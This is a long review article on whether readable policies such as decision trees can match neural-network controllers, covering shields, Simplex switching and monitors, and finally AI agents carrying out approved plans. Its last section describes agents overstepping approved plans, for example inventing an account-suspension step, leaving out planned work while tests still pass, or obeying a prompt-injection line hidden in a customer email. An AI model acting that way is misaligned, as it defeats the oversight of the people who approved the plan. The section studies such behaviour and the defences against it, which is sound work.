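One of her examples is COMPAS, the commercial program that predicts reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. In another project, she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Reading the models brought larger gains because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

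Rudin's explanation involves the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Because the data are finite, many models that make different predictions may be almost equally accurate. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a simpler function can closely approximate, in which case the simpler function belongs to the set too. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data. She presents this as a theory and concedes that the simple model may be hard to find.

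### Why control may be different

Nobody can predict reoffending very accurately, because much of what determines it is missing from the records. Many models can therefore perform about equally well. A simulator can keep producing data for as long as the developer runs it, so the shortage of data that enlarges the Rashomon set in Rudin's argument is less severe.

Small differences in accuracy also matter more in control than in prediction. A model that is 1 percentage point less accurate at predicting reoffending makes one more mistake per 100 people. A drone controller that chooses wrongly in 1 percent of its decisions averages one mistake per flight of 100 decisions, and one mistake may be enough to lose the drone.

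Mathematical guarantees offer little reassurance. Dispoto and colleagues give a lower limit on the simpler policy's expected total reward minus the network's:

*A* − γ*D*² / (2(1 − γ)³).

*A* is the average gain or loss from taking the simpler policy's actions in the states the network visits, as measured by the network's value function. *D* measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are in the state where they differ most, and γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies *D*² by 495,000. If the two policies always choose different actions in even one state, *D* is 2, and the formula allows for a loss of almost 2 million. No policy can earn more than 100 if each reward is between 0 and 1, so the actual loss has to be measured in experiments.

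In control, policies can also perform equally well for a reason that isn't part of Rudin's argument. Many decisions don't affect the result, and several routes may lead to the same goal. This is why dtControl could shrink some policies to a single node. There can therefore be many good policies even when the developer knows the task perfectly.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for a narrower kind of tie, between policies that behave identically. They trained several networks to imitate the same optimal policy, each from different random starting weights. They then calculated every state each network could reach and every transition between those states, and kept the networks that matched exactly. Some of these responded most strongly to different features, so even complete knowledge of a policy's behaviour doesn't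 reveal which features it responds to most strongly. But every policy they compared was a network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a simple policy would usually be among the good ones.

### A proof for mazes

For one kind of task, a readable policy can provably perform as well as any neural network. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) considers an agent that moves one step at a time on a grid with *d* dimensions and *k* box-shaped obstacles. It proves that some decision tree always takes a shortest route to the goal, and that the tree's depth grows no faster than log *k* + 2^*d*.

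In two dimensions, the proof begins by extending the sides of every obstacle into lines that cross the whole maze and adding two more lines through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangles, each completely blocked or completely free. An agent that needs to go five steps right and three steps up takes eight steps in any order, so it can rearrange its moves to leave each rectangle at a corner without making the route longer. The tree therefore only has to find the agent's rectangle and choose the best of its four corners.

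With 100 obstacles, up to 201 lines in each direction form up to 40,804 rectangles. Eight yes/no questions are enough to find the column, eight more find the row, and three comparisons select the corner, so a reviewer could follow any one decision in 19 steps. But the theorem limits the depth of the tree, not the number of leaves. A reviewer who spent a minute on each rectangle would need 28 days without a break to check them all.

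The proof also relies on assumptions that few machines satisfy. The obstacles must be boxes aligned with the grid, the algorithm must know where they are, and each move must have a predictable result. Mansour and colleagues do allow moves to fail at random, provided the agent stays where it is and the chance of failure is the same everywhere. A gust that pushes a drone sideways violates these conditions. The number of dimensions must also be small, because 2^*d* exceeds a million at *d* = 20.

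The paper leaves open whether the result extends beyond mazes. It notes that strong unreadable policies exist for Go, chess and Atari games, and that nobody has found readable equivalents. This doesn't prove that none exist.

### Trees in games and simulations

Kohler and colleagues turned policy trees into editable Python programs and report that, on a varied set of tasks, the programs performed as well as the teacher policies they were trained to imitate. Some of the same researchers distilled about 40,000 policies for a larger comparison in 2025. In that comparison, readable policies matched the expert networks on simple tasks, but the best type varied from task to task. A developer may therefore have to try several types before concluding that a readable policy performs worse than a network. None of the readable policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game in which each state consists of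 180 numbers.

Qian and colleagues compared trees with logistic regression, which scores each action by adding up weighted features, as the bridge drone's small network does. The table shows how much of the original network's reward each method kept. PPO, DQN and A2C are standard training methods.

| Task | Network's training method | Tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% |
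| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| Moon lander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| Moon lander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |
| Moon lander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |

The trees did worst on the moon lander, the only one of the three tasks with named physical features, so trees can lose performance even when their features are ideal for a reader. There, the tree chose the same action as the DQN in 78.0 percent of states, compared with 73.0 percent for logistic regression, but it earned less than a quarter of the regression's reward.

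The 198.4 percent figure also suggests that the DQN network was far from the best possible policy. A readable policy that matches its teacher network performs well only if the network does. The A2C networks for the two video games were an even less useful standard. They repeated a single action throughout, so a one-leaf tree matched them perfectly.

### A tree that outperformed its teacher

This caution applies to one of the most striking results for readable policies, reported in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026). Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural network to operate a simulated electrical grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Every five minutes, the controller chooses one of 219 actions, most of which change how equipment is connected to divert power from overloaded lines.

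The network was trained with PPO for 200,000 steps. Its actions were then recorded only in states where at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit. A tree with 100 leaves was fitted to these records, as was a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 larger trees. Each controller then ran the grid in 100 new episodes, which ended after three weeks or when the grid failed.

| Controller | Nodes | Lasted one week | Lasted two weeks | Lasted three weeks | Average reward |
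|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | – | 26 | 8 | 3 | 1,821 |
| Network | – | 72 | 53 | 37 | 4,530 |
| Tree | 199 | 85 | 72 | 59 | 5,584 |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 85 | 72 | 59 | 5,581 |

The tree lasted three weeks in 59 episodes, compared with 37 for the network used to train it. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The forest had almost a thousand times as many nodes and did no better, so the tree's small size doesn't seem to have limited its performance.

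The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 percent of test states. That would be far too low if a board approved the tree and then let the network run, but it is no objection to deploying the tree itself, which may be better where the two differ. The network responded mainly to how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree mostly checked which equipment was connected where. Grid operators think in similar terms, which could make the tree easier for them to check. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules based on connections may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

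A policy could also score well despite risky moments. The tree completed one episode even though it briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so the episode still counted as a success.

The main weakness of the comparison is the teacher network. At the end of training, its estimates of future reward explained only about 15 percent of the variation in results. Its choices were also still quite random, with an entropy of about 1.40, equivalent to choosing evenly among four actions. The tree always takes the same action in a given state, and Dmitruka and Freivalds think this is one reason it did better. They could have tested this by making the network always take its preferred action, but they didn't include such a controller among their four. Part of the tree's advantage may therefore come from removing the randomness, which a developer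 could do without a tree.

The task may also have suited a small tree. The teacher mostly chose one of two actions, and in the top three levels of the tree, a single branch covers 89.6 percent of the samples and leads to one of those two actions. The experiment is good evidence that a readable policy can beat the network it came from. Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge that longer training or a different kind of network might change the result.

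### Comparisons in high-stakes settings

Published work on real infrastructure includes some encouraging results, though the black-box competitor is not always a strong one.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reports a decision tree for bridge maintenance, with one question and two leaves, that performed about as well as a neural network trained for the same task. The question combines several measurements in a weighted sum. An agency could add its own rule above it, such as requiring repairs when more than 10 percent of the structure is in the worst condition category. The comparison is direct, but a task that one question can solve may leave little room for a network to do better.

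An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, extracted decision trees for controlling heating and cooling in buildings. They report that the trees significantly outperformed current model-based reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns a model of the building and uses it to choose actions. They also describe model-free methods, which learn without such a model, as promising, so outperforming model-based methods doesn't establish that trees are the best option.

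*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests six ways of training a neural network to decide when to charge and discharge a battery on a research campus in Germany. The best network earned more than the existing controller. The researchers used decision trees to approximate the existing controller and to explain the networks, but not to run the battery, so we don't know how much a tree would have earned. They also cite a comparison for heat pumps in which the best network beat hand-written rules and came close to a planner with an explicit model of the building. A tree fitted to a good controller is a stronger competitor than hand-written rules, so that result doesn't rule out a tree that performs as well as the network.

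Comparisons are harder in medicine because doctors can't try out an unproven policy on patients. Researchers usually have to judge it from old records, which contain little evidence about treatments that doctors rarely chose. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore recommends fitting a tree to doctors' past decisions, which groups patients by the treatment they tended to receive, and deriving the new policy from that tree. It also reports a prevailing view that deep reinforcement learning is not ready for healthcare. The sepsis network that reached the best possible survival rate did so only in a simplified model, so it may not perform as well in a hospital.

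Gross and colleagues describe a study by Spieker and others that trained graph neural networks and large combinations of decision trees to predict a self-driving car's actions. Explanations for the same predictions differed greatly between models with similar accuracy. A person can't read either kind of model as a whole. In aircraft collision avoidance, a neural network did better on most simulated measures than the explicit table it compressed, but that table was far too long to read, so we can't infer from the comparison how a short tree would do.

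*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies a neural network to a tokamak, a fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. The network takes raw magnetic signals and sends commands to the coils. It must be fast because instabilities can grow within milliseconds. A decision tree would be fast enough, but the signals don't directly reveal the plasma's shape and position. A readable controller would have to use another program to calculate these first, or base its branches on the raw signals.

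### What causes a gap

When a tree does worse than a network, the developer needs to know why, because some causes are much easier to remove than others.

Raw images are the clearest obstacle to readable policies performing as well as neural networks. The networks that Qian and colleagues trained on video games received four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A tree could test whether one pixel is darker than a threshold, but that would barely help locate a ghost. VIPER's Pong tree avoided this problem by using the positions of the ball and paddle as inputs.

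A small tree is also less likely to be enough when there are many variables, but the total matters less than how many variables a good decision depends on at once. The electrical grid has well over 100 variables, and a tree with 100 leaves was enough because a few connections and two actions mattered most. Seaquest has 180 variables, and no readable policy solved it. Similarly, Dispoto and colleagues point out that in financial trading, prices barely move most of the time, so a simple policy can lose little money if it copies the expert at the few moments when they move more.

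Continuous actions cause a different problem, because an ordinary leaf gives one fixed action. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, distilled a network that balances a pole on a cart by applying any force between −3 and 3. The resulting tree was seven questions deep, so it could use at most 128 forces. Both the tree and the network kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 tests. But the network held the pole nearly still, while the tree rocked it from side to side by rapidly reversing the force. On a real machine, this could wear out the motor.

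The paper reports a swing of about 0.5 radians each way, but a run counts as a failure beyond 0.2095 radians, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The experiment is still a useful warning that policies with equal scores can differ in ways that matter to an engineer. Leaves that contain formulas, like the regions of Deproost and colleagues, can reduce this problem.

Networks that carry information forward from earlier decisions can also have an advantage over trees. An extra feature can give a tree the information it lacks, such as whether the drone has already hovered, if someone knows what to record. The four frames in the video games serve the same purpose, since a single frame doesn't show which way a ghost is moving.

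The gap may also come from the method used to find the tree. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) built very simple tasks with known optimal trees and reported that direct reinforcement learning consistently failed to find those trees. They also note that the best tree for a task may be very different from the tree that best imitates a network, as in the frozen-lake comparison. A poor tree is therefore weak evidence that no good one exists, unless a program has searched every tree of that size.

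### Is a tree readable if a network supplies its features?

To avoid fitting a tree to raw images, a developer can use a network to turn each image into a few numbers, then fit the tree to those. Qian and colleagues' trees matched the networks in Ms. Pac-Man this way, using unnamed features such as F13.

The published diagrams also leave out most of the detail. They show only the first three levels of each tree, but the scores that matched the network's came from the full, unpruned trees. The diagrams are easy to follow, but they don't show what the features mean or all of the questions about them.

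Suppose a drone's tree has the rule "if F13 is above 0.81, move away from the bridge". To learn when the drone will move away, a safety board has to find out which images make F13 exceed 0.81. That depends on the neural network that computes F13, so the board still has to test or verify something it can't read.

The board is in a better position if the network's output has a name, such as "a person is on the bridge". It can then judge the rule "if a person is on the bridge, move away" without knowing how the network works. It can also test the network separately on thousands of labelled photographs and count how often it misses someone. The board can't test F13 this way, because nobody can say what its correct value would be.

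Naming a feature doesn't guarantee that the network detects what the name suggests. A detector that had learned to recognise orange jackets would pass the test if every worker in the photographs wore one, but it would miss a worker in a grey coat. The board would still read the tree correctly, but the drone would follow the wrong branch because of the detector's error.

Rudin describes a partial remedy for image recognition, in which the network compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images and bases its answer on the similarities. To identify a bird, it might match the head and throat to those of a clay-coloured sparrow. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. A reviewer could use the matches to discover that the drone's detector was comparing jackets instead of people, although the measure of similarity still comes from a network.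 Qian and colleagues suggest using models that process both images and text to give their features meanings. A board would then also need evidence that each description fits what its feature measures.

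## Can a readable plan and a learned policy be combined?

A tree whose features come from a network already combines readable and unreadable parts. Engineers have built other combinations that let a network control the machine but reduce what a safety board has to take on trust. The board might read limits on the network's actions, a simple backup controller, the order of steps in a task, or a tree that runs beside the network and interrupts it when the two disagree.

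### A shield around the network

A *shield* checks each action before the machine performs it and replaces any action that would break a specification. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how software computes one from a specification and a model of the environment. The risk of taking action *a* in state *s* is

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*′).

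Here P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, and *r*(*s*′) is the probability of an eventual violation from there if the machine acts as safely as possible. The set of safe actions contains those whose risk is no higher than a chosen threshold δ:

safe(*s*) = {*a* : risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ δ}.

If the network's action is in this set, the machine performs it. If not, the shield substitutes a safe action, such as the one the network rates highest. If no action is safe, the shield can choose the least risky one.

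The bridge drone's spare charge is its remaining charge minus the charge it needs to fly home. The specification requires spare charge to stay above 0. As in the battery certificate, inspecting or hovering for one interval uses up to 4 points of spare charge, and flying home uses none.

| Spare charge | Safe actions | Network's choice | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | inspect, hover, return, land | inspect | inspect |
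| 3 points | return, land | inspect | return |

This calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so the board can approve the shield without reading them, and the developer can retrain the network without changing the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced the method to reinforcement learning, emphasises this independence. But the shield enforces only its specification. Landing always counts as safe here because the specification doesn't mention where the drone lands, so the second manufacturer's network could still land it in the river.

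The threshold applies to each decision separately. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a shield ignores the risk a machine has already taken. If a network took a 1 percent risk at each of 100 decisions, 63 percent of flights would end in a violation.

Shields are usually large lookup tables, so a board may need help to read the shield itself. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. Its table had 232,216 entries, but a tree with 555 nodes could represent it. At one minute per leaf, a reviewer could read that tree in under five hours. The paper also gives a 57-node tree that only sorts states by how dangerous they are, with further trees of about 45 nodes each to explain which actions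 the shield allows. A reviewer who read all these trees would still not have read the network that chooses among the allowed actions.

### What shields cost and how they fail

In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) tested a shield on a learned policy that flies a simulated drone through forests. The shield stores obstacles for 15 seconds after the camera detects them and limits the drone's speed towards them. The policy flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield.

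| Result | Network alone | Network with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

The shield prevented most of the crashes, but many more flights ran out of time. The crash rate was still far too high for real use. This shield has no formal guarantee, partly because it works from what the camera has seen rather than a complete model of the forest.

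Overrides can also reduce performance. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares shielding with a method that repairs a safety certificate once for each new obstacle. Across 200 runs in each setting, the repair method always succeeded, while shielding succeeded in 97 percent of runs in one setting and 99 percent in another. Shielding needed between 241 and 1,354 interventions per setting. In the setting where it succeeded 97 percent of the time, its average reward was 6 percent lower than the repair method's, and it took six times as much computing time.

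A developer can reduce overrides by verifying the network first. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), the shield acts only in the region where the verifier could not prove the network safe. In the paper's tests, the robots had no safety violations and the shield rarely intervened.

A shield can fail when its model is wrong. Suppose the bridge drone gets a heavier camera, and inspecting for one interval now uses 6 points of spare charge. The shield's model still has this as 4, so the shield allows an inspection at 5 points, which leaves the drone without enough charge to get home. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) checks whether the shield and the environment still use the same physical parameters after a change. It also measures the intervention rate, the share of visited states in which the shield blocks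 the network's choice. A high rate suggests that the two are poorly matched.

Developers often have to estimate the model's probabilities from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a shield based on a single best estimate of each probability can permit unsafe behaviour. Using a range of estimates is safer but may block useful actions. In an example by Brorholt and colleagues, the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 percent, and the limit is 20 percent. A cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. If a cautious shield blocks too much during training, the agent may never collect the data needed to narrow the range.

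Readable policies can also need shields. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend hard limits on actions and a conservative fallback for their power-grid decision tree, even though an operator can read it.

### Switching to a trusted controller

A shield corrects individual actions, whereas the *Simplex architecture* switches control of the machine to another controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which can be a neural network, normally runs the machine and needs no guarantees. A simpler, trusted controller has to keep the machine safe, though it may perform less well. A decision module monitors the machine and switches between the two controllers.

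The board reads and verifies the trusted controller and the switching rule but does not read the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller doesn't have to do everything the network can. The drone's backup might only be able to stop and fly home. A small tree that copies the network too poorly to be reviewed in its place could still serve as the trusted controller, because it only has to act safely from the states in which it takes over.

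The switch has to happen while the trusted controller can still recover. Suppose the drone flies towards a bridge pier at its top speed of 6 metres per second, and the trusted controller can slow it by 3 metres per second each second. Braking takes 6² / (2 × 3) = 6 metres. The drone also needs 0.24 seconds to start responding, the delay in Lee's simulations, and the decision module checks only every half second. The drone can travel another 4.4 metres in those 0.74 seconds, so the module has to switch when the pier is about 10.5 metres away. If it waits until the pier is 5 metres away, the drone hits it at 3.8 metres per second, even at full braking.

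The module therefore has to act before the machine reaches an unsafe state. To do this, it must identify the *recoverable states*, those from which the trusted controller can avoid a violation. The network may stay in control only if every state the machine could reach before the next check is recoverable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes calculating these reachable states while the machine runs, which is useful only if the calculation finishes in time.

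Aviation engineers call this kind of protection *runtime assurance*. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters works similarly, although it takes over from a human pilot. It keeps predicting the path of an emergency climb and starts the climb when waiting longer would bring the aircraft too close to the ground.

The trusted controller must also be reliable. Lee's shield takes over completely when the drone gets too close to an obstacle, and in a pilot test of its first version, 10 of 11 crashes happened while the shield was in control. The shield was moving the drone into space outside the view of its forward-facing camera, and eight of the ten collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera. In the next version, the drone retreats along the path it has just flown, and six of its seven collisions were with obstacles in view.

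Switching early reduces performance, since the drone abandons an inspection that the network might have completed safely. A more capable trusted controller can recover from more states, so the module can switch later, but such a controller is also likely to be longer and harder to verify.

### A readable plan that calls learned skills

The board could also approve the order of steps and leave each step to a network. A plan for the drone might be "fly to the pier, inspect the bearing, then return", with a learned *skill* for each step. Robot programmers often write such plans as *behaviour trees*, which arrange skills under conditions and recheck those conditions many times during a run. *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026) used behaviour trees for a four-legged robot because developers can build and test each part separately. But some constantly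 active parts overrode the robot's basic navigation and made the robot worse at reaching its goal. Testing the parts separately had not been enough to show how they would work together.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, used readable rules to choose between learned skills in Seaquest, the submarine game that none of the readable policies in Kohler and colleagues' comparison solved. The rules are:

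1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to rescue, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

An earlier logic-based policy that chose individual moves needed 16 rules and an average of 23.56 checks per decision, while the new system needs three checks. The new system also earned more reward and rescued more divers than the ordinary networks in the comparison. But as Emunds and colleagues acknowledge, the rule and check counts leave out the skills, which are still neural networks. A reviewer can approve "if oxygen is low, surface" without knowing whether the surfacing network will avoid sharks.

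Failures in individual skills can add up quickly. *SkillWeaver* (2026) reports success rates for learned robot skills during a search for useful training data. The robot succeeded at opening drawers and other sliding parts 53.7 percent of the time, picking up objects 89.9 percent, placing them 79.6 percent and closing sliding parts 69.5 percent. If failures were independent, a plan to open a drawer, pick up an object, place it inside and close the drawer would succeed only 27 percent of the time. A reviewer would have no reason to reject that plan, because every step in it is sensible.

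Adding a branch for failure to the written plan can help. With one retry at each step, the success rate rises to 68 percent, provided the robot notices each failure and the failed attempt does no damage. A drone that hits a pier, for example, would probably be damaged.

*Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025) reports success rates of 95 and 91 percent for two skills that a robot uses to insert a rack into a holder. The robot completed the whole task in 23 of 25 trials (92 percent). Twenty-five trials are too few for a strong conclusion, since the result is also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 23 percent.

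### Policies that blend rules and networks

In the Seaquest system, one skill is in control at any moment. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, mix the two kinds of policy within a single decision. A set of readable rules and a neural network each give every action a probability, and the agent combines them:

π(*a*) = β × π_network(*a*) + (1 − β) × π_rules(*a*).

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the situation. In the game Kangaroo, readable rules raise it when a monkey or a falling coconut is close. Suppose the rules give "climb" a probability of 0.9 and the network gives it 0.1. If nothing is nearby and β is 0.1, the agent climbs with probability 0.82. If a monkey approaches and β rises to 0.8, the probability falls to 0.26.

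The table compares scores on a scale where an average human player scores 100.

| Game | Blended policy | Best network | Best other symbolic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 474.4 | 98.4 | 149.7 |
| Seaquest | 94.7 | 61.3 | 58.2 |
| Donkey Kong | 48.4 | 28.4 | 25.1 |

The blended agents also kept earning rewards in versions of the games without enemies or other hazards, where a standard network earned nothing. *GRAIL* (2026) uses the same blended architecture.

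The drawback for a safety board is that the network has the most influence when the agent is in danger, which is when the board would most like to know what will happen. The rules mostly guide the agent when nothing threatens it. A developer can round β to 0 or 1, which at least lets an investigator see whether the rules or the network determined an action.

*Mixtures of expert trees* avoid unread skills. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) uses a weighted sum of the features to choose between several decision trees, and the chosen tree selects the action. For cart-pole, two single-leaf trees were enough, so the whole policy is a one-line rule that pushes the cart right or left depending on whether a weighted sum of four measurements exceeds −1. This policy matched the original network in over 99 percent of states, compared with 97 percent for a VIPER tree six questions deep.

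A solver can check the entire mixture, but this took up to 336 seconds with eight trees, compared with at most 11.7 with two. *SMOSE* (2024) applies a similar idea to continuous control with small, simple experts. It also distils decision trees to explain when the policy uses each expert. These trees approximate the selection rule, so their accuracy matters if a board relies on them.

### Running a tree beside the network

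When a board approves a tree and the developer deploys the network, nobody may notice when the tree and the network first disagree. To catch this, the developer could keep the approved tree on the machine and compare the two at every decision. The machine would perform the action if both chose it, and otherwise switch to a fallback, such as flying home.

The fallback can't be the tree's action, because the machine would then follow the tree in every state and the network would have no effect.

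Let *D* be the share of flights with at least one disagreement, and *q* the probability that the fallback fails after taking over. Without the monitor, the network's added risk could be as high as *D*. With it, the bound becomes:

failure probability ≤ tree's failure probability + *D* × *q*

If fidelity is 99.9 percent, each flight involves 100 decisions and disagreements are independent, *D* is 9.5 percent. If the drone fails to get home in one of every 100 attempts, the monitor reduces the added risk from 9.5 to about 0.1 percentage points.

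The monitor also checks the states that occur in operation, whereas offline fidelity is measured only on sampled states. If the network responds to the lost radio link and the tree responds to the bridge deck, the monitor detects the disagreement the first time the link drops in open air, before the drone acts.

The drawback is that the monitor ends some flights early. *D* is also the share of flights it interrupts, and it rises to 63 percent at 99 percent fidelity. With Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees, the monitor would interrupt almost every full-length run. Many of these disagreements would be harmless, such as a choice between two equally good routes. The developer could ignore cases in which the network rates both actions about equally, but the board would then be trusting the network's own estimates.

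The monitor can't detect mistakes that the tree and the network share, and distillation makes shared mistakes likely because the tree learns from the network's actions. Only the board's review of the tree, or a separate shield, could catch them. Vasic and colleagues suggest using a solver to find inputs on which two models differ. A developer can do this before deployment to find disagreements between the tree and the network, although it is much harder when one of the models is a large network.

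Few experiments have directly tested a tree and a network monitoring each other. Related systems compare several networks, or several outputs of the same one. In Lee's drone, five parts of a network predict what will happen next, and the drone slows down or hovers if their predictions diverge. The chip-design system in *AI-Driven, Timing-Aware Power Optimization* (2026) switches to a fixed rule when its models disagree and logs those decisions separately. A safety board could use such a log to see how often the fallback runs. However, disagreement among networks suggests only that they are uncertain, and doesn't show that the machine has departed from something the board approved.

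*RESCUE* (2026) tests whether intervening when a monitor raises an alarm helps a robot more than letting its policy continue. One of the monitors draws eight possible actions from the same policy and measures how much they differ. The researchers set the alarm thresholds to aim for false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs. At that rate, a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs would be interrupted needlessly about 50 times for each real failure, even if the monitor caught every failure.

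| Design | What the board reads | What runs | What stays unread | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Specification, environment model and safe actions | Network, with unsafe actions replaced | How the network chooses among safe actions | The model is wrong, or the specification omits a harm |
| Simplex | Trusted controller and switching rule | Network until the switch, then the trusted controller | The network | The switch comes too late, or the trusted controller can't recover |
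| Readable plan with learned skills | Order of steps and conditions for each | The plan, with a network for each skill | How each skill works | A skill fails, or skills interfere with each other |
| Tree beside network | Tree and fallback | Both, with the fallback after a disagreement | Why the network chooses its actions | Both make the same mistake, or constant interruptions make the machine useless |

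## Does approving an AI agent's written plan settle what it will do?

Software developers already work with readable plans that a learned policy carries out. An *AI agent* here is a language model that can call tools, such as programs that read files or send email. In the "plan mode" of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, the agent studies the code, writes a plan for changing it, and waits for the developer's approval. It then makes the changes on its own.

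Approving an agent's written plan resembles approving a decision tree that imitates a neural network, then deploying the network. The developer reads the plan, but the language model, a learned policy with unreadable weights, chooses every action. Its state includes all the text in its context, such as files, error messages and the approved plan. The comparison isn't exact, because the plan is part of the agent's input as it works and can influence its actions, whereas the tree is never part of the network's input. The surrounding software can also make the plan more or less binding.

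### One office task under three arrangements

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to chase overdue invoices, and the agent proposes this plan:

1. Find every invoice that is more than 30 days overdue.
2. Look up each customer's address in the customer list.
3. Email each customer a polite reminder with the invoice attached.
4. Send the manager a summary.

In the loosest arrangement, this plan is prose that the agent may revise, and only the model's training makes the agent keep to the four steps. If a customer is missing from the list, the agent might take an address from an old email. It might also add a step that suspends the accounts of customers who don't reply.

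A stricter arrangement has a fixed list of permitted steps, and separate software blocks everything else, much like a shield. The agent may read invoices and the customer list, send emails to addresses on that list, and write to the manager. It can no longer suspend an account, but it could still send one customer's invoice to another or send the same reminder five times, because each of those emails is a permitted step.

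The strictest arrangement turns the plan into a program:

1. Take the next invoice in the accounts folder. Skip it if it is paid or no more than 30 days overdue.
2. Look up the customer's address in the customer list. If there is none, note this in the summary and go to the next invoice.
3. Call the model to write a polite reminder.
4. Email the reminder and the invoice to that address, then go to the next invoice.
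5. After the last invoice, send the manager the summary.

An ordinary interpreter, like the one that runs Python scripts, carries out these steps and calls the model only for step 3. The model could still promise an unauthorised discount, but it can't choose who receives the email.

| Decision | Prose plan | Permitted steps | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which invoices are overdue | Model | Model | Fixed |
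| Who receives each reminder | Model | Model, within the customer list | Fixed |
| How many reminders to send | Model | Model | Fixed |
| Wording of the reminder | Model | Model | Model |
| Whether to suspend an account | Model | Fixed | Fixed |

CaMeL, a published design of the strictest kind, protects against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that one model writes a Python program for the task, while a second model processes untrusted material and can't influence the program's sequence of steps. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the interpreter that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before every tool call. In a standard test, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks with a modest loss of usefulness. If a customer's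 email contained the line "send all invoices to this new address", the manager's program would still use the customer list.

Some features of Python make a program hard to analyse before it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore suggests a simpler language with explicit conditions and a limit on how many times each loop can repeat. Any program in such a language could be written out as a branching plan, with the model's answers among the outcomes.

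### How often agents depart from their plans

Most plan modes use prose plans. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked 16 developers to plan two new features for a bookmark manager. Each developer planned one feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other in Waypoint, a review tool that displays the agent's assumptions, accepts comments on individual passages, and attaches checks to each phase of the work. Agents then carried out all 32 approved plans without supervision.

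The researchers traced 51 specific requests that the developers had added to the plans. The agents fulfilled 11 of 18 requests with ordinary plan mode and 31 of 33 with Waypoint. The samples are small and the requests differed between the two groups, so the size of the gap is uncertain. All 32 results passed the researchers' tests of the required features, including one in which the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. A developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the missing work.

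Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured departures from plans on a larger scale in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* Three models wrote their own plans and then acted one step at a time with the plan in view. A run counted as following the plan if the agent carried out every checkable step in the planned order, even if it took other actions in between.

| Type of task | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
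|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Recorded web tasks | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
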